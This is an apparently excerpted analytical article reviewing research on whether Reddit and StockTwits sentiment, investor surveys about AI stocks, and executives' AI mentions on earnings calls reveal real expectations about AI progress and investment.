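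### The effect on the next day's prices

Wagner and Metzler then tested whether the index predicts the S&P 500, which tracks about 500 large US companies. They used only r/wallstreetbets posts and standardized the S&P 500 in the same way. Their regression also controls for the previous five days' prices, expected market volatility and the day of the week.

A one-point rise in the Reddit index was associated with the S&P 500 being 0.0204 standard deviations higher the next day. If the S&P 500 stood at 6,000 and its standard deviation over the past year were 300 points, that would be about 6 points, or 0.1%. The association is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but a gain that small would be hard to collect after trading costs.

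Part of even this effect reflects moods and prices that were already known. When Wagner and Metzler kept only the part of the index that these couldn't explain, the coefficient fell to 0.0117. The result held when they excluded the unusual year of 2021, and when they removed the engagement weights, which could have included later information because people keep upvoting a post for days. It lost statistical significance when they standardized over two years instead of one. They also found no effect on trading volume, though one would be expected if optimistic posters go on to buy. But their volume figures cover all investors, so they might not show a small change in retail trading.

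The next-day effect was 0.0375 when the S&P 500 was falling from a peak to a low at least 5% below it, 3.4 times the 0.0109 found at other times. Frightened posters may be more likely to act on what they write. But a trader could not have known at the time which figure applied, because nobody can tell that a market has reached its low until it has recovered.

For AI shares, Wagner and Metzler compared posts that mentioned any of 41 companies with an index of those companies' shares from January 2023 to April 2026. The coefficient was 0.0122 and not statistically significant (p = 0.105). Bitcoin's coefficient was almost the same, 0.0117, and was significant, but that test used 2,307 days of data, compared with 746 for AI. The AI result may therefore reflect a shortage of data more than a real difference from Bitcoin.

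The AI index jumped when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can reflect news about AI. It also reflects many other things, because its 41 companies include Apple, Tesla, Uber, several electric utilities and Trane, which makes air conditioners.

### Older and larger tests

Economists found much the same thing during the dot-com boom. Antweiler and Frank (2004) reported in *Is All That Talk Just Noise?* that messages on stock boards had a statistically significant but economically small effect on returns. The messages predicted volatility better, and disagreement between posters was associated with heavier trading. In *Internet Stock Message Boards and Stock Returns*, Antweiler and Frank (2002) examined more than 35 million Yahoo! Finance messages from 1999 to 2001 and found that the most-discussed stocks later had unusually poor returns. Nvidia was the most-mentioned company in MarketWise's count,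 but one boom is weak evidence for how the next one will go.

The amount of talk about GameStop, a video game retailer, was also more informative than its tone. In early 2021, hedge funds were betting against the company with borrowed shares. Users of r/wallstreetbets bought the stock in large numbers, and as the price rose, funds had to buy shares back at a loss, which drove the price higher still. For *Predicting stock prices with ChatGPT-annotated Reddit sentiment*, Kmak, Chmurzyński and colleagues (2025) collected about seven million posts from January to March 2021. The number of comments had a correlation of 0.52 with GameStop's share price, compared with 0.05 for sentiment, which was scored by a model they had trained on ChatGPT's labels.

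These figures cover three months of a very unusual episode in the market, and price changes also helped to predict the number of comments. A comment count mostly shows that something is happening and doesn't indicate which way a price will move.

Averaging all posts together may hide the few that contain real analysis. Chen, Peng and Zhou (2024), in *Wisdom or Whims?*, used language models to sort 96 million StockTwits messages, posted between 2010 and June 2023, by the kind of reasoning in them. About 69% mentioned no strategy, and their sentiment didn't predict returns. Bullish messages about a company's business came before higher returns the next day, while those based on price charts came before lower returns, and that effect lasted up to a week.

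Messages with a long-term focus also did better than short-term ones, whatever the strategy. That is mildly encouraging for the Motley Fool posters who argued about Nvidia's software and competitors, since their posts took a long-term view of the business. But Chen and colleagues still scored such messages on short-run returns.

The mix of reasoning may explain why studies of the same site disagree. Cookson and colleagues found that returns were 1.9% lower than expected over the five trading days after bullish posts on StockTwits. The shortfall was 2.3% when the poster had seen only one side of the argument in the previous month, and about a percentage point smaller when the poster had seen both sides equally.

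### Before and after GameStop

Forum research seems to have become less useful after the GameStop short squeeze of January 2021. *Place Your Bets?* (Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues, 2024) found that due diligence posts on r/wallstreetbets predicted both returns and news about companies' cash flows before the squeeze, but not after it. In a 2021 draft of the paper, the average "buy" recommendation came with a 1.1% return over two days, followed by another 2% over the next month and nearly 5% over the next quarter.

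The forum had grown from about 1.7 million members to 8.5 million in a single month. Far more posts now promoted stocks that were attracting attention or that a wave of buyers might push up, and accuracy fell mostly in those posts. Chen and colleagues also found a decline on StockTwits, which was worst among messages based on charts. Bradley and colleagues suggest, in a passage quoted by Such Science, that readers who can tell good research from bad may still find r/wallstreetbets useful. Nearly all the forum discussion of the AI boom dates from after the change.

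This history also weakens the result most favorable to the forum. Buz and de Melo (2023), in *Democratization of Retail Trading*, compared r/wallstreetbets with more than 16,000 recommendations from investment banks between 2018 and early 2022. They turned posts into recommendations by counting phrases such as "buy" and "don't buy" near the names of S&P 500 companies. The forum's average returns were competitive with those of the best banks, and it was better than almost all of them at spotting the top performers.

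More than half of that period came before GameStop. Buz and de Melo also used the list of companies that were in the S&P 500 in March 2022, some of which had joined only because their shares had soared. Tesla, a forum favorite, joined in December 2020. Testing old recommendations on a list of later winners makes anyone who liked fast-growing companies look like a better stock picker than they were, and forum users probably liked those companies more than bank analysts did. Research co-authored by Thibaut Morillon, an assistant professor at Elon University, found no evidence that following r/wallstreetbets is a winning strategy.

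### From share prices to AI progress

All of these tests score posts over days, weeks or at most a few months:

| Study | What the posts had to predict | Longest period tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kmak and colleagues | GameStop and AMC share prices | 1 day |
| Wagner and Metzler | S&P 500, AI shares, Bitcoin | 5 trading days |
| Cookson and colleagues | Returns on single stocks | 5 trading days |
| Bowles and colleagues | Returns on large companies | 10 trading days |
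| Bradley and colleagues | Returns and cash-flow news | About 3 months |

None of these studies measures how accurate a forecast about AI was. The cash-flow test by Bradley and colleagues comes closest, because news about Nvidia's cash flow partly reflects how many AI chips its customers want.

Researchers could test a forum's forecasts about AI with questions such as whether Nvidia's data-center revenue will exceed a stated figure next quarter, or whether any model will pass a stated score on a named benchmark by June. They would need a probability from the forum for each question, and polling posters directly would be better than inferring it from their posts. Posts rarely contain probabilities, and language models are poor at inferring even a rough time horizon. When Wagner and Metzler had GPT-5.1 label posts as short-term, long-term and so on, its repeated answers matched the first only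 75% of the time.

If researchers used digital twins instead, they would also have to ask the same language model the same questions without showing it any posts, since only the difference between the two sets of answers could come from the forum. They would have to store every answer before the outcome was known, as Bowles and colleagues did, because a model asked today what investors expected in 2024 may have been trained on text that describes what happened.

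The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose AI experts give an event a 60% chance and the forum gives it 80%. The average is 70%:

| | Experts (60%) | Forum (80%) | Average (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
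| It doesn't happen | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The forum adds information if the posters' average forecast is more accurate than the experts' forecasts over many questions. It should also be more accurate than a simple rule based on Nvidia's recent share price, because posters grow more bullish when prices rise and their forecasts might add nothing to what the price already shows.

Such a test would take years. If adding the forum improved the experts' score by 0.02 on average, and the improvement varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, researchers would need about 225 independent questions to distinguish the improvement from luck. At 20 questions a quarter, a test that began in January 2027 would reach that number near the end of 2029. In practice it would take longer, because the questions would not all be independent, since one strong new model could settle a dozen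 of them at once.

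## What investors tell surveys and whether they trade on it

Financial companies already poll investors about AI, some every quarter. A poll can reach people who never post on a forum, and everyone answers the same questions. But most of these companies sell investments or advice, and they ask mainly about what people might buy.

### Four polls

The trading platform eToro commissions a quarterly poll of retail investors in 13 countries, and its *Retail investors back China over US in global AI race* (2026) gives the results for May 2026. The Motley Fool, which sells stock recommendations, surveyed American adults in November 2025 and describes the results in *Retail AI investors stay bullish on AI stocks, Motley Fool survey finds*, published by KRDO. The fund manager Janus Henderson surveyed wealthier Americans for its *2026 Investor Survey* (2026). Finimize polled members of its online investing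 community for *40% of retail investors use AI for research weekly* (2026).

| Sponsor and date | Who answered | What they answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eToro, May 2026 | 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries | Whether AI-related stocks will rise or fall | 44% rise, 17% fall |
| Motley Fool, November 2025 | 2,600 US adults, investors or not | Whether companies investing heavily in AI will deliver strong long-term returns | 62% confident |
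| Janus Henderson, 2026 | 1,000 US investors with at least $250,000 to invest | Whether such companies will deliver better long-term returns than others | 48% confident |
| Finimize, May–June 2026 | 2,808 members of its community | Their own AI investments | 44% increasing them |

The two 44% figures match by coincidence. One is a forecast of prices, and the other describes what people are doing with their own money.

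A year before eToro's May poll, 55% of respondents expected AI stocks to rise and 11% expected them to fall. Most of the drop in optimism since then came in one quarter. Finance Magnates' *Retail Investors Turn Cooler on AI Stocks* reports that the optimistic share was 52% in late 2025 and 43% in February 2026, its lowest level since eToro first asked in late 2024. Even a perfectly random sample of 11,000 people has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the move from 43% to 44% in May could be sampling error. The February respondents were also forecasting prices for 2026, and if the May question had the same deadline, it covered seven months instead of ten.

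The gap between the Motley Fool's 62% and Janus Henderson's 48% may have several causes. Janus Henderson used a stricter standard, because a company can deliver strong returns without beating the rest of the market. Its respondents were also older. Nearly half were 62 or over, and only 30% of that group were confident, compared with 76% of Millennials. But age can't explain the whole gap. If Millennials, Generation X and the older group had been equally large, the overall figure would have been about 54%, still well below 62%.

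People who already own AI stocks are much more confident than everyone else. In the Motley Fool's survey, 93% of these owners expected strong long-term returns, 36% planned to buy more over the next year and only 7% planned to cut back. They answered in a month when AI shares were falling. But people buy stocks they believe in, and owners who had lost confidence may already have sold before the survey.

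Finimize's members seem to have grown more worried since their June answers. Investment Week's *Retail investors sceptical of AI and IPOs* (2026) covered the community's September poll. Investment Week's *Retail investors still fear an ‘AI bubble’ despite steep sell-off* (2026) reports that in the next poll, members' biggest concern heading into 2027 was an AI bubble. Professionals share this fear. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) reports that 34% of fund managers in Bank of America's November 2026 poll named an AI bubble as the top "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage.

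### Afraid for a year, hopeful for five

Janus Henderson found that 67% of its respondents were concerned about an AI bubble or an AI-driven market fall hurting their finances within 12 months. Yet 61% expected AI to have a positive effect on market returns over five years. At least 28% must have given both answers, since the two shares add up to 128%.

The two answers are compatible. If share prices fall 30% in the first year and then rise 15% a year for four years, they end up 22% higher than they started. An investor who expects this can reasonably fear the coming year and still expect to profit over five years.

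Respondents could also be concerned about a crash without expecting one, as a homeowner can worry about a fire that has a 1% chance of happening. Only 19% were "very concerned" about a bubble. The long-term optimism was mild too. Of the 61% who expected a positive long-term effect on returns, three-quarters expected a "modest" effect and the rest a major one.

Many people who say they are keeping or avoiding AI investments don't know what they own. Roughly three-quarters of the respondents planned to keep their AI exposure about the same over the next year. But nearly half believed they had no AI exposure, which Janus Henderson considers highly unlikely because ordinary funds hold so many AI companies. And 58% were uncomfortable with having more than 10% of their portfolio in AI, although anyone whose savings are in an S&P 500 index fund is probably well above that already.

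### Why the sponsor matters

These sponsors do publish unflattering results. The Motley Fool reported that 41% of its respondents thought AI stock prices were speculative and disconnected from companies' actual business, while 26% thought they were sustainable. Sponsors have more influence over the questions they ask and how they explain the results.

In 2025, when more than half of eToro's survey respondents were optimistic, the company's strategist called AI "one of the most powerful growth stories in the market" in *Retail investors flock to AI tools*. After the share fell to 44%, the same strategist said that investors were becoming more selective and looking across platforms, chipmakers and infrastructure for the next returns. eToro is a trading platform, and both comments give readers a reason to trade.

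Most investors in the survey said AI would improve returns, usually modestly, over five years. Two people at Janus Henderson made stronger claims. Portfolio manager Denny Fish said in Family Wealth Report's *US Investors Fret Over AI But See Positive Return Impact* that "there will be no bigger secular theme than AI in our lifetime." He added that the coming split between winners and losers would create opportunities for active managers like those at Janus Henderson, who pick stocks for a fee. His colleague McNurney (2026) wrote in *Investor Survey* that most investors see AI as "a durable, long-term structural force".

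The Motley Fool has an even more obvious commercial interest. Its article on the survey, carried by Finviz as *The Motley Fool's 2026 AI Survey*, includes an advertisement for the company's list of the ten best stocks to buy.

### What investors seldom say

None of these results shows when investors expect AI to gain any particular ability. An investor who expects AI to replace most office workers by 2028 and one who expects slightly better chatbots could both tell eToro that AI stocks will rise.

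eToro's respondents came closest to discussing AI itself when they chose the country best placed to lead the "AI race". Worldwide, 47% chose China and 46% the United States. American investors disagreed, with 63% naming their own country and 41% naming China. (Those figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose both.) But nobody could score these answers as forecasts, since the published results don't define what it would mean to lead or say by when.

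A survey of the Swedish public shows that ordinary people can answer more precise questions. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and those who answered yes chose one of six time ranges, from less than a year to more than 20 years.

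| Development | Share expecting it ever to happen |
|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| A major rise in unemployment | 40.9% |
| A major improvement in living standards | 40.3% |
| A major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Machines that can do every type of job as well as people | 28.4% |

Respondents expected the medical breakthroughs within 6 to 10 years. They expected machines that can do every job to be more than 20 years away, or after 2044. When the paper appeared, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2031.

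The last two rows look odd, because more people expected machines to outgrow human control than expected them to match people at every job. Respondents may have thought that a machine could excel at strategy and still be unable to fix a sink. Or they may not have checked that their answers were consistent, since most of them had never considered the questions before. AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, so the Swedish public might well give earlier dates today.

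These respondents were members of the public, and nobody knows how the dates they gave related to their savings. But an investor survey could easily ask the same two-part question. If it also recorded what the investors owned, it would show whether people with short AI timelines hold more AI stocks.

### Experiments that change people's minds

A survey can show that people who are optimistic about AI own more shares, but not whether optimism led them to buy or owning the shares made them optimistic. Researchers address this by giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing what the groups do next.

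The most relevant trial comes from Germany's central bank. In *Beliefs about AI and Financial Markets*, Beutel and Stockerl (2024) planned to survey about 9,000 firms and 4,000 households in the last quarter of 2024. One-third would read about the likely benefits of AI for firms and the economy, one-third would read about its risks, and the rest would read nothing. All would then be asked what they expected of economic growth and share prices. The trial's public registry entry lists no results, so it is still unknown whether reading about AI's benefits raised Germans' expectations for share prices, or whether reading about its risks lowered them.

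*Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a completed experiment on workers rather than investors. The researchers surveyed 4,144 full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. One group read that, according to a well-known study, generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs. Another group read the same sentence with the figure 47%. Before and after, all participants estimated how many jobs AI would replace within 1, 5 and 10 years, and forecast inflation, investment and economic growth.

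Employees in both countries revised their estimates toward the figure they had read, but they drew different conclusions from it:

| Effect of expecting AI to replace more jobs | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation forecast | Higher | No significant change on average |
| Investment forecast | Higher among creative workers | Lower among more educated people, higher among less educated people |
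| Demand for labor in the short term | No comparable finding | Weaker, especially among more educated people |
| Willingness to use AI at work | Higher | No increase |

A change in people's beliefs about AI can therefore leave the average economic forecast almost unchanged, because some people revise their forecasts upward and others downward. This makes it risky to infer beliefs about AI from economic forecasts.

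The employees may also have been reacting to the word "replaced". The studies behind the two figures estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, which can mean that AI helps with part of the work. Aoki and colleagues avoided "exposed" because they thought people would interpret it in different ways. They also gave no date for when AI would replace the jobs because the original estimates had none.

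In an experiment within Janus Henderson's survey, respondents forecast the S&P 500's return over the next 12 months, learned that either an AI or professional strategists predicted a rise of 20% or more, and then forecast again. The average forecast started at 5.2% and rose to 8.4% after the AI's prediction or 11.0% after the professionals'. These increases closed 22% and 39% of the gap between the initial forecast and 20%.

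A prediction that the index would fall by 20% or more had about the same effect from either source, lowering the average forecast by 7.4 percentage points when it came from an AI and 7.6 points when it came from professionals. Investors seem to distrust an AI mainly when it is optimistic, which may be wise given how bullish the chatbot was in the r/wallstreetbets experiment. The survey experiment also shows that people hold the expectations they report loosely, since one sentence with no supporting argument more than doubled the average forecast. Some respondents may have repeated what they had just read, and nobody checked whether they later traded on it.

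### When other people are optimistic

The economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a contest in which people try to guess which faces others will find prettiest. If he was right, an investor's own opinion of AI matters less than what they think other investors believe.

Gorodnichenko and Yin (2024), in *Higher-Order Beliefs and Risky Asset Holdings*, tested this with employed American investors. In November 2023 they asked the investors what return they expected from the S&P 500 and what return they thought other investors expected. The two answers had a correlation of 0.51, so people tended to think that others agreed with them, but far from always. The researchers then told some randomly chosen investors about past growth in company earnings, which mostly changed their own expectations. They told others what investors in general expected, which mostly changed their beliefs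 about others' expectations. Three months later, everyone reported what they owned.

Investors held more stocks after becoming more optimistic themselves, but fewer after coming to think that other people were more optimistic. A 10% increase in what they thought others expected reduced the share of their portfolio in stocks by 5.8 percentage points, or by 14.2 points with their own expectations held constant. The first figure is smaller because learning that others are hopeful also makes investors a little more hopeful themselves, which partly offsets the reduction.

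Gorodnichenko and Yin explain the result with a model of fast and slow traders. A fast trader who learns that everyone is optimistic can buy at once and sell to the others at a higher price. A slow trader can buy only after the news has affected the price. If the price then looks low given how optimistic others are said to be, the slow trader concludes that the news wasn't as good as it seemed and buys less. The investors' behavior fits the model in one respect, since the negative effect was larger among people who thought they reacted slowly to financial news. That finding is less certain because it comes from smaller groups.

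The trial was about the stock market as a whole, and participants reported their own holdings. But if the same thing happens with AI stocks, a headline that most investors are bullish on AI could lead some readers to sell. Surveys that cover only people's own opinions would not detect this.

### How little portfolios follow beliefs

In *Five Facts About Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) compared what investors say with what they own. They surveyed a random sample of American clients of Vanguard, one of the world's largest fund managers, every two months from February 2017, and matched more than 20,000 responses from ten rounds to account records. The average respondent had nearly $500,000 at Vanguard, so mistakes could be expensive.

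When clients expected stocks to return one percentage point more over the next year, they held only 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks. A standard textbook formula gives a much larger response. It sets the share of a portfolio in stocks at

(*μ* − *r*) / (*γσ*²),

where *μ* is the expected return on stocks, *r* is the return on safe assets, *σ* is the standard deviation of yearly stock returns and *γ* measures how much the investor dislikes risk. If *σ* is 20% and *γ* is 4, an extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share in stocks by 0.01/(4 × 0.04), or about 6 percentage points. Clients who paid attention, traded often and trusted their own opinions came closer. They responded about five times as strongly as the average client, which is still only 3.5 points.

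Fear of a crash had even less effect. When clients thought a fall of more than 30% was one percentage point more likely, they held 0.1 percentage points less of their portfolio in stocks. By that estimate, an investor who decides AI is a bubble and raises the chance of such a crash from 10% to 30% would move 2% of the portfolio out of stocks, or $10,000 out of $500,000. This small effect could help explain why two-thirds of Janus Henderson's respondents worried about a bubble while most of them planned to do nothing.

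Changes in belief also barely helped to predict when a client would trade. People sell shares because they need a new roof or have lost a job, and they go months without looking at their accounts. When clients did trade, their beliefs helped to explain whether they bought or sold, and how much. A fall in optimism like the one eToro recorded in early 2026 may therefore take a long time to show up in sales. Vanguard's clients may be unusually patient, though, since many people choose the company to buy funds and hold them.

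Giglio and colleagues surveyed many of the same clients repeatedly, so they could separate lasting differences between people from changes over time. Between 50% and 60% of the variation in beliefs came from some clients being consistently more optimistic than others. Age, wealth, gender and location explained little of this difference. Changes in the average over time accounted for only about 1% of the variation, though quarterly polls usually lead with them.

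Professionals may not be very different. Giglio and colleagues point to research in which public pension funds responded about as weakly to their own forecasts as these clients did. But fund managers do seem to have acted on their worries in late 2026. *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* (פדובה, 2026) reports that Bank of America's November poll showed growing fears of overinvestment in AI and a historic drop in fund managers' technology holdings. Only 3% expected a recession, so they were retreating from technology rather than from shares in general.

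### Where retail money went

Records of retail trades are harder to interpret than surveys. The $5.4 trillion that retail investors traded in 2025 includes purchases and sales of every kind of share and fund, so it doesn't show how much new money went into AI. More detailed figures tend to come from single trading platforms, whose customers may not be typical of retail investors.

The platforms' data suggest that retail investors moved from famous AI companies to their suppliers during 2026. *Why investors dashed for AI bottlenecks during Q2* (McEvoy, 2026) reports that eToro's users sought out memory-chip makers and energy providers between April and June. In October, *Investitorii români reduc expunerea pe giganții tehnologici* (Burlacu, 2026) described Romanian investors cutting their holdings of the technology giants in favor of energy, chips and infrastructure. MP Materials, a rare-earths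 company, had the biggest increase in Romanian shareholders.

This extends the picks-and-shovels argument from Nvidia to whatever Nvidia's customers might run short of. Buyers could still get the timing wrong, as memory-chip shares fell in July, just after the quarter in which eToro's users had sought them out. A count of shareholders also doesn't measure how much each of them invested.

The trades also differ a little from what investors told eToro that spring. In its survey, 31% of respondents said large technology platforms would bring the best returns in the AI market over five years, and 28% chose chipmakers. The survey respondents and the platform's users are different groups, and people may buy stocks for the next few months that they wouldn't choose to hold for five years. Motives are also hard to infer from trades. Retail investors who bought Nvidia on the day of the DeepSeek sell-off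 in January 2025 may have believed that demand for AI chips would hold up, or they may buy anything that has just become cheaper.

An investor who believes in AI but doesn't want to choose companies can buy a thematic fund, which holds shares connected to one idea. These funds have a poor record. *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space*, by Itzhak Ben-David and co-authors, found that specialized exchange-traded funds lost about 6% a year, after adjusting for risk, in their first five years. High fees didn't explain the losses. Fund companies tended to launch them when investors were already excited about a theme and the shares were overpriced.

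## What companies say about AI on earnings calls

Executives know things about AI that forum users and survey respondents can only guess, such as how many chips their company has ordered and what its customers are asking for. They discuss some of this on quarterly earnings calls, which anyone can listen to. But they also want investors to think well of the company, so listeners have to judge which statements to believe.

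### How a call works

On a typical earnings call, the chief executive and the finance chief read prepared remarks and then take questions, nearly all of them from professional analysts. A call runs to about 8,000 words, according to *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies* (Jha, Qian and colleagues, 2023), and thousands of companies hold one every quarter. Nobody can read them all, so researchers now use language models to analyze the transcripts.

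Near the start of an earnings call, someone usually warns that it will include "forward-looking statements", to help protect the company from lawsuits. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, a US law passed in 1995, investors who sue over a failed forecast generally lose if the company identified it as a forecast and warned of the main risks to it, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The law doesn't protect statements about the present or the past, and it doesn't stop regulators from bringing a case. An executive therefore takes much less legal risk by predicting that AI will halve the cost of customer service than by saying that it already has.

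### Counting mentions

Butters (2026) reports in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”* that FactSet found the term "AI" in the transcripts of 337 S&P 500 earnings calls about the first quarter of 2026, or 68% of the total. That was the most in at least ten years.

| Quarter that the calls reported on | Calls mentioning AI |
|---|---|
| April–June 2023 | 177 |
| January–March 2024 | 212 |
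| April–June 2024 | 212 |
| October–December 2024 | 241 |
| January–March 2025 | 210 |
| April–June 2025 | 292 |
| July–September 2025 | 306 |
| October–December 2025 | 334 |
| January–March 2026 | 337 |

The first figure comes from *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing “AI” on Q2 Earnings Calls* (Butters, 2023). *More Than 40% of S&P 500 Companies Have Cited “AI”* (Butters, 2025) reports the drop in early 2025, which may have happened because new US tariffs took up so much of that season's calls. Small differences between the figures mean little because FactSet recounts old quarters using the index's current members.

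The number of earnings calls that mention AI has almost stopped rising, partly because some industries have little room left for an increase. Among information technology companies, 97% of calls already mention it. A passing remark also counts the same as an hour of discussion, and a call presumably counts even if an analyst asked about AI and the company had nothing to say about it.

Mentions of AI were still growing quickly in mid-2026. On S&P 500 calls outside the technology sector, they were about 2.7 times the previous year's level, according to Daily Chartbook's *AI-related mentions on S&P 500 earnings calls excluding Information Technology* (2026). European executives mentioned AI more than four times per call on average, compared with an average of 0.5 since 2016, according to Bloomberg figures reported by 龙 in *华尔街多头信心大振*.

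Whether a company mentions AI on its earnings call is a poor predictor of how its shares will do. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, shares of companies that mentioned AI on their first-quarter calls rose 13.1% on average, and shares of the others rose 7.7%. But the median company that mentioned AI gained 5.5%, less than the 6.2% for the others, so a few big winners account for the higher average. In the previous quarter's comparison, the companies that mentioned AI had the smaller average gain. FactSet (2026) found that they had gained 1.5% between the end of December and March 10, compared with 5.6% for the rest.

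### From spending plans to superintelligence

Executives' claims about AI vary greatly in how easily outsiders can check them, and claims about spending are the easiest to check. On its call for the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet reported capital expenditure of $24 billion and said, "We're continuing to invest aggressively", in a passage quoted in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026). It also told investors to expect $91 billion to $93 billion for the whole of 2025, and it spent about $91 billion. This forecast was easier to get right than most, because Alphabet controls its own spending and three-quarters of the year was already over.

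The AI revenue that companies report is hard to check. In January 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that its AI business had passed an annual "run rate" of $13 billion, up 175% in a year. A run rate is the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a full year. Auditors check Microsoft's total revenue, but its accounts had no separate line for AI. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which products the figure included, or how Microsoft divided the price of a subscription that contains both AI and ordinary software.

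Profits can be even more misleading. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) reports that Amazon's earnings for the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mainly from its investment in Anthropic. Alphabet's earnings included a net gain of $98.0 billion, mostly because shares it owned had risen in value. Investors could mistake these profits for proof that customers were paying for AI, when part of the money came from other investors valuing the companies' holdings more highly.

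Companies also claim that AI saves them money or time. In January 2026 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of AI coding agents. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how Meta measures output, and 30% more code may not create 30% more value. Companies also choose which results to announce. State of AI's *Fortune 500 Earnings Calls* cites a Goldman Sachs finding that productivity rose by about 30% in software development and customer service, but the finding covers only companies that had measured it, and those that expected disappointing results had less reason to measure.

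Layoffs are particularly doubtful evidence. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) cites reports that executives often attribute job cuts to AI because investors prefer an efficient company to a struggling one, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that many of these layoffs would have happened anyway.

Claims about what AI will be able to do matter most for AI timelines, and they are the hardest to score. On Meta's January 2025 call, Mark Zuckerberg predicted that it would become possible in 2025 to build an AI agent with roughly the coding ability of a good mid-level engineer. This was a better forecast than most, because it named a skill and a year. Coding agents did improve a great deal in 2025, but Zuckerberg proposed no test for that level of ability, so both his admirers and his critics could claim to have been right.

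The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) found only 29 companies that had mentioned artificial general intelligence in their filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission since 2023. That is less than a tenth of the number that mentioned AI on an earnings call in a single quarter. Almost all corporate talk about AI therefore treats it as a product or a tool, and has no bearing on whether AI will transform the economy by some date.

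### Whether investment talk predicts investment

Jha and colleagues provide the most careful evidence that executives' statements contain information about spending. They gave ChatGPT 74,429 transcripts from 3,863 companies, covering 2006 to 2020, asked how each company expected its capital expenditure to change, and turned the answers into a score for each call. The scores agreed well with the investment plans that finance chiefs at the same companies had reported in a separate survey.

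Companies with higher scores went on to invest more for up to nine quarters. A score one standard deviation higher was followed by extra investment worth 0.51% of the company's assets over that period, or $510 million for a company with $100 billion of assets. The score helped predict investment even after accounting for the company's share price, cash flow and past spending. It was most informative for small companies, young products and competitive industries, where outsiders know least.

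To check that ChatGPT wasn't relying on knowledge of later events, Jha and colleagues removed dates and the names of companies, people and products from the transcripts, and separately tested calls held after the model's training data ended. Their main results held in both tests. But all of these calls took place before the AI spending boom, and executives may have had less reason to exaggerate their plans then.

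Shares tended to rise around calls with high scores but did worse afterwards. A score one standard deviation higher was followed by a return 1.83 percentage points lower over the next quarter, or about 1.4 to 1.5 points lower after standard adjustments. One explanation is that companies invest most when investors are willing to accept low returns. Another is that investors overreact on the day of the call. Either way, buying shares after hearing ambitious plans can lead to poor returns, even if the executive is telling the truth about the company's investment.

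Kalyani and Li, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of St. Louis and San Francisco, looked specifically at optimism about AI. They found every sentence in a call that contained a term such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT", counted the positive and negative words in those sentences, and calculated

(positive words − negative words) / total sentences in the call.

A call of 400 sentences with 12 positive and 4 negative words about AI scores 0.02. A company counts as "AI-positive" if its score is at least one standard deviation above the average for 2012 to 2025. Almost a quarter of listed US companies met that standard by the third quarter of 2025, compared with almost none in 2016.

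In the first three quarters of 2025, investment by AI-positive companies grew about 25 percentage points faster than investment by the rest. This is weaker evidence that companies act on their optimism than it seems, because most of the AI-positive group's growth came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. AI-positive companies added 11 percentage points to the growth of physical investment, and 10 of those points came from the ones in the top 1% of all companies by assets. Many of the smaller AI-positive companies barely increased their investment. They may have spent more on AI in ways that these figures don't include, since a company that rents computing power from Amazon records it as an operating expense rather than an investment.

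The link is also recent. In 2023, investment grew more slowly at AI-positive companies than at others. Kalyani told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, that a 2024 analysis, "AI Hype or Reality?", had found no correlation between talk about AI and investment.

Job postings provide another check on these claims. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) used a language model to find calls from about 15,000 companies on which executives described actually adopting generative AI. Industries where more companies reported adoption in 2024 also had more companies mentioning generative AI in job postings. This suggests that the claims at least partly reflect real adoption, but because the comparison is between industries, it doesn't show that a particular company that claims to use AI is hiring people who can.

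### Productivity gains, mostly in the future

If AI were already transforming companies, executives would probably report results as well as plans. In the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), Ozkan, Kalyani and Sullivan searched about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 listed US companies for sentences about productivity. They then used a language model to label each sentence by whether it was about AI, whether it described productivity as rising or falling, and whether the change had already happened.

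IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* reports that AI's share of sentences about productivity rose from 1.5% in the last quarter of 2022 to 15.6% in the last quarter of 2025. About 95% of the AI sentences referred to future gains, and 95% described productivity as increasing. For the other sentences, both figures were about 75%.

Executives' optimism is not limited to AI. The Washington Post's *What do execs really think of the economy?* (2026) analyzed hundreds of calls and found that executives grew more optimistic during 2025 while consumers grew gloomier. Executives describe productivity gains from AI as already achieved much less often than other productivity gains. The law gives them a reason to prefer the future tense, because it protects forecasts but not claims about results, but that reason applies equally to both kinds of gains.

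Official statistics did not show much gain either. US productivity, after adjusting for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment, grew only 0.07% over the year to March 2026. Ozkan suggested to Lichtenberg that the statistics may miss some real gains, because when AI makes something like marketing material very cheap to produce, its price falls too. Kalyani expects the gains to come later, since new technologies have usually taken 20 to 30 years to spread, and for AI to raise productivity within three to five "would be a huge change". The 20-to-30-year estimate comes from earlier technologies, none of which could help to improve itself.

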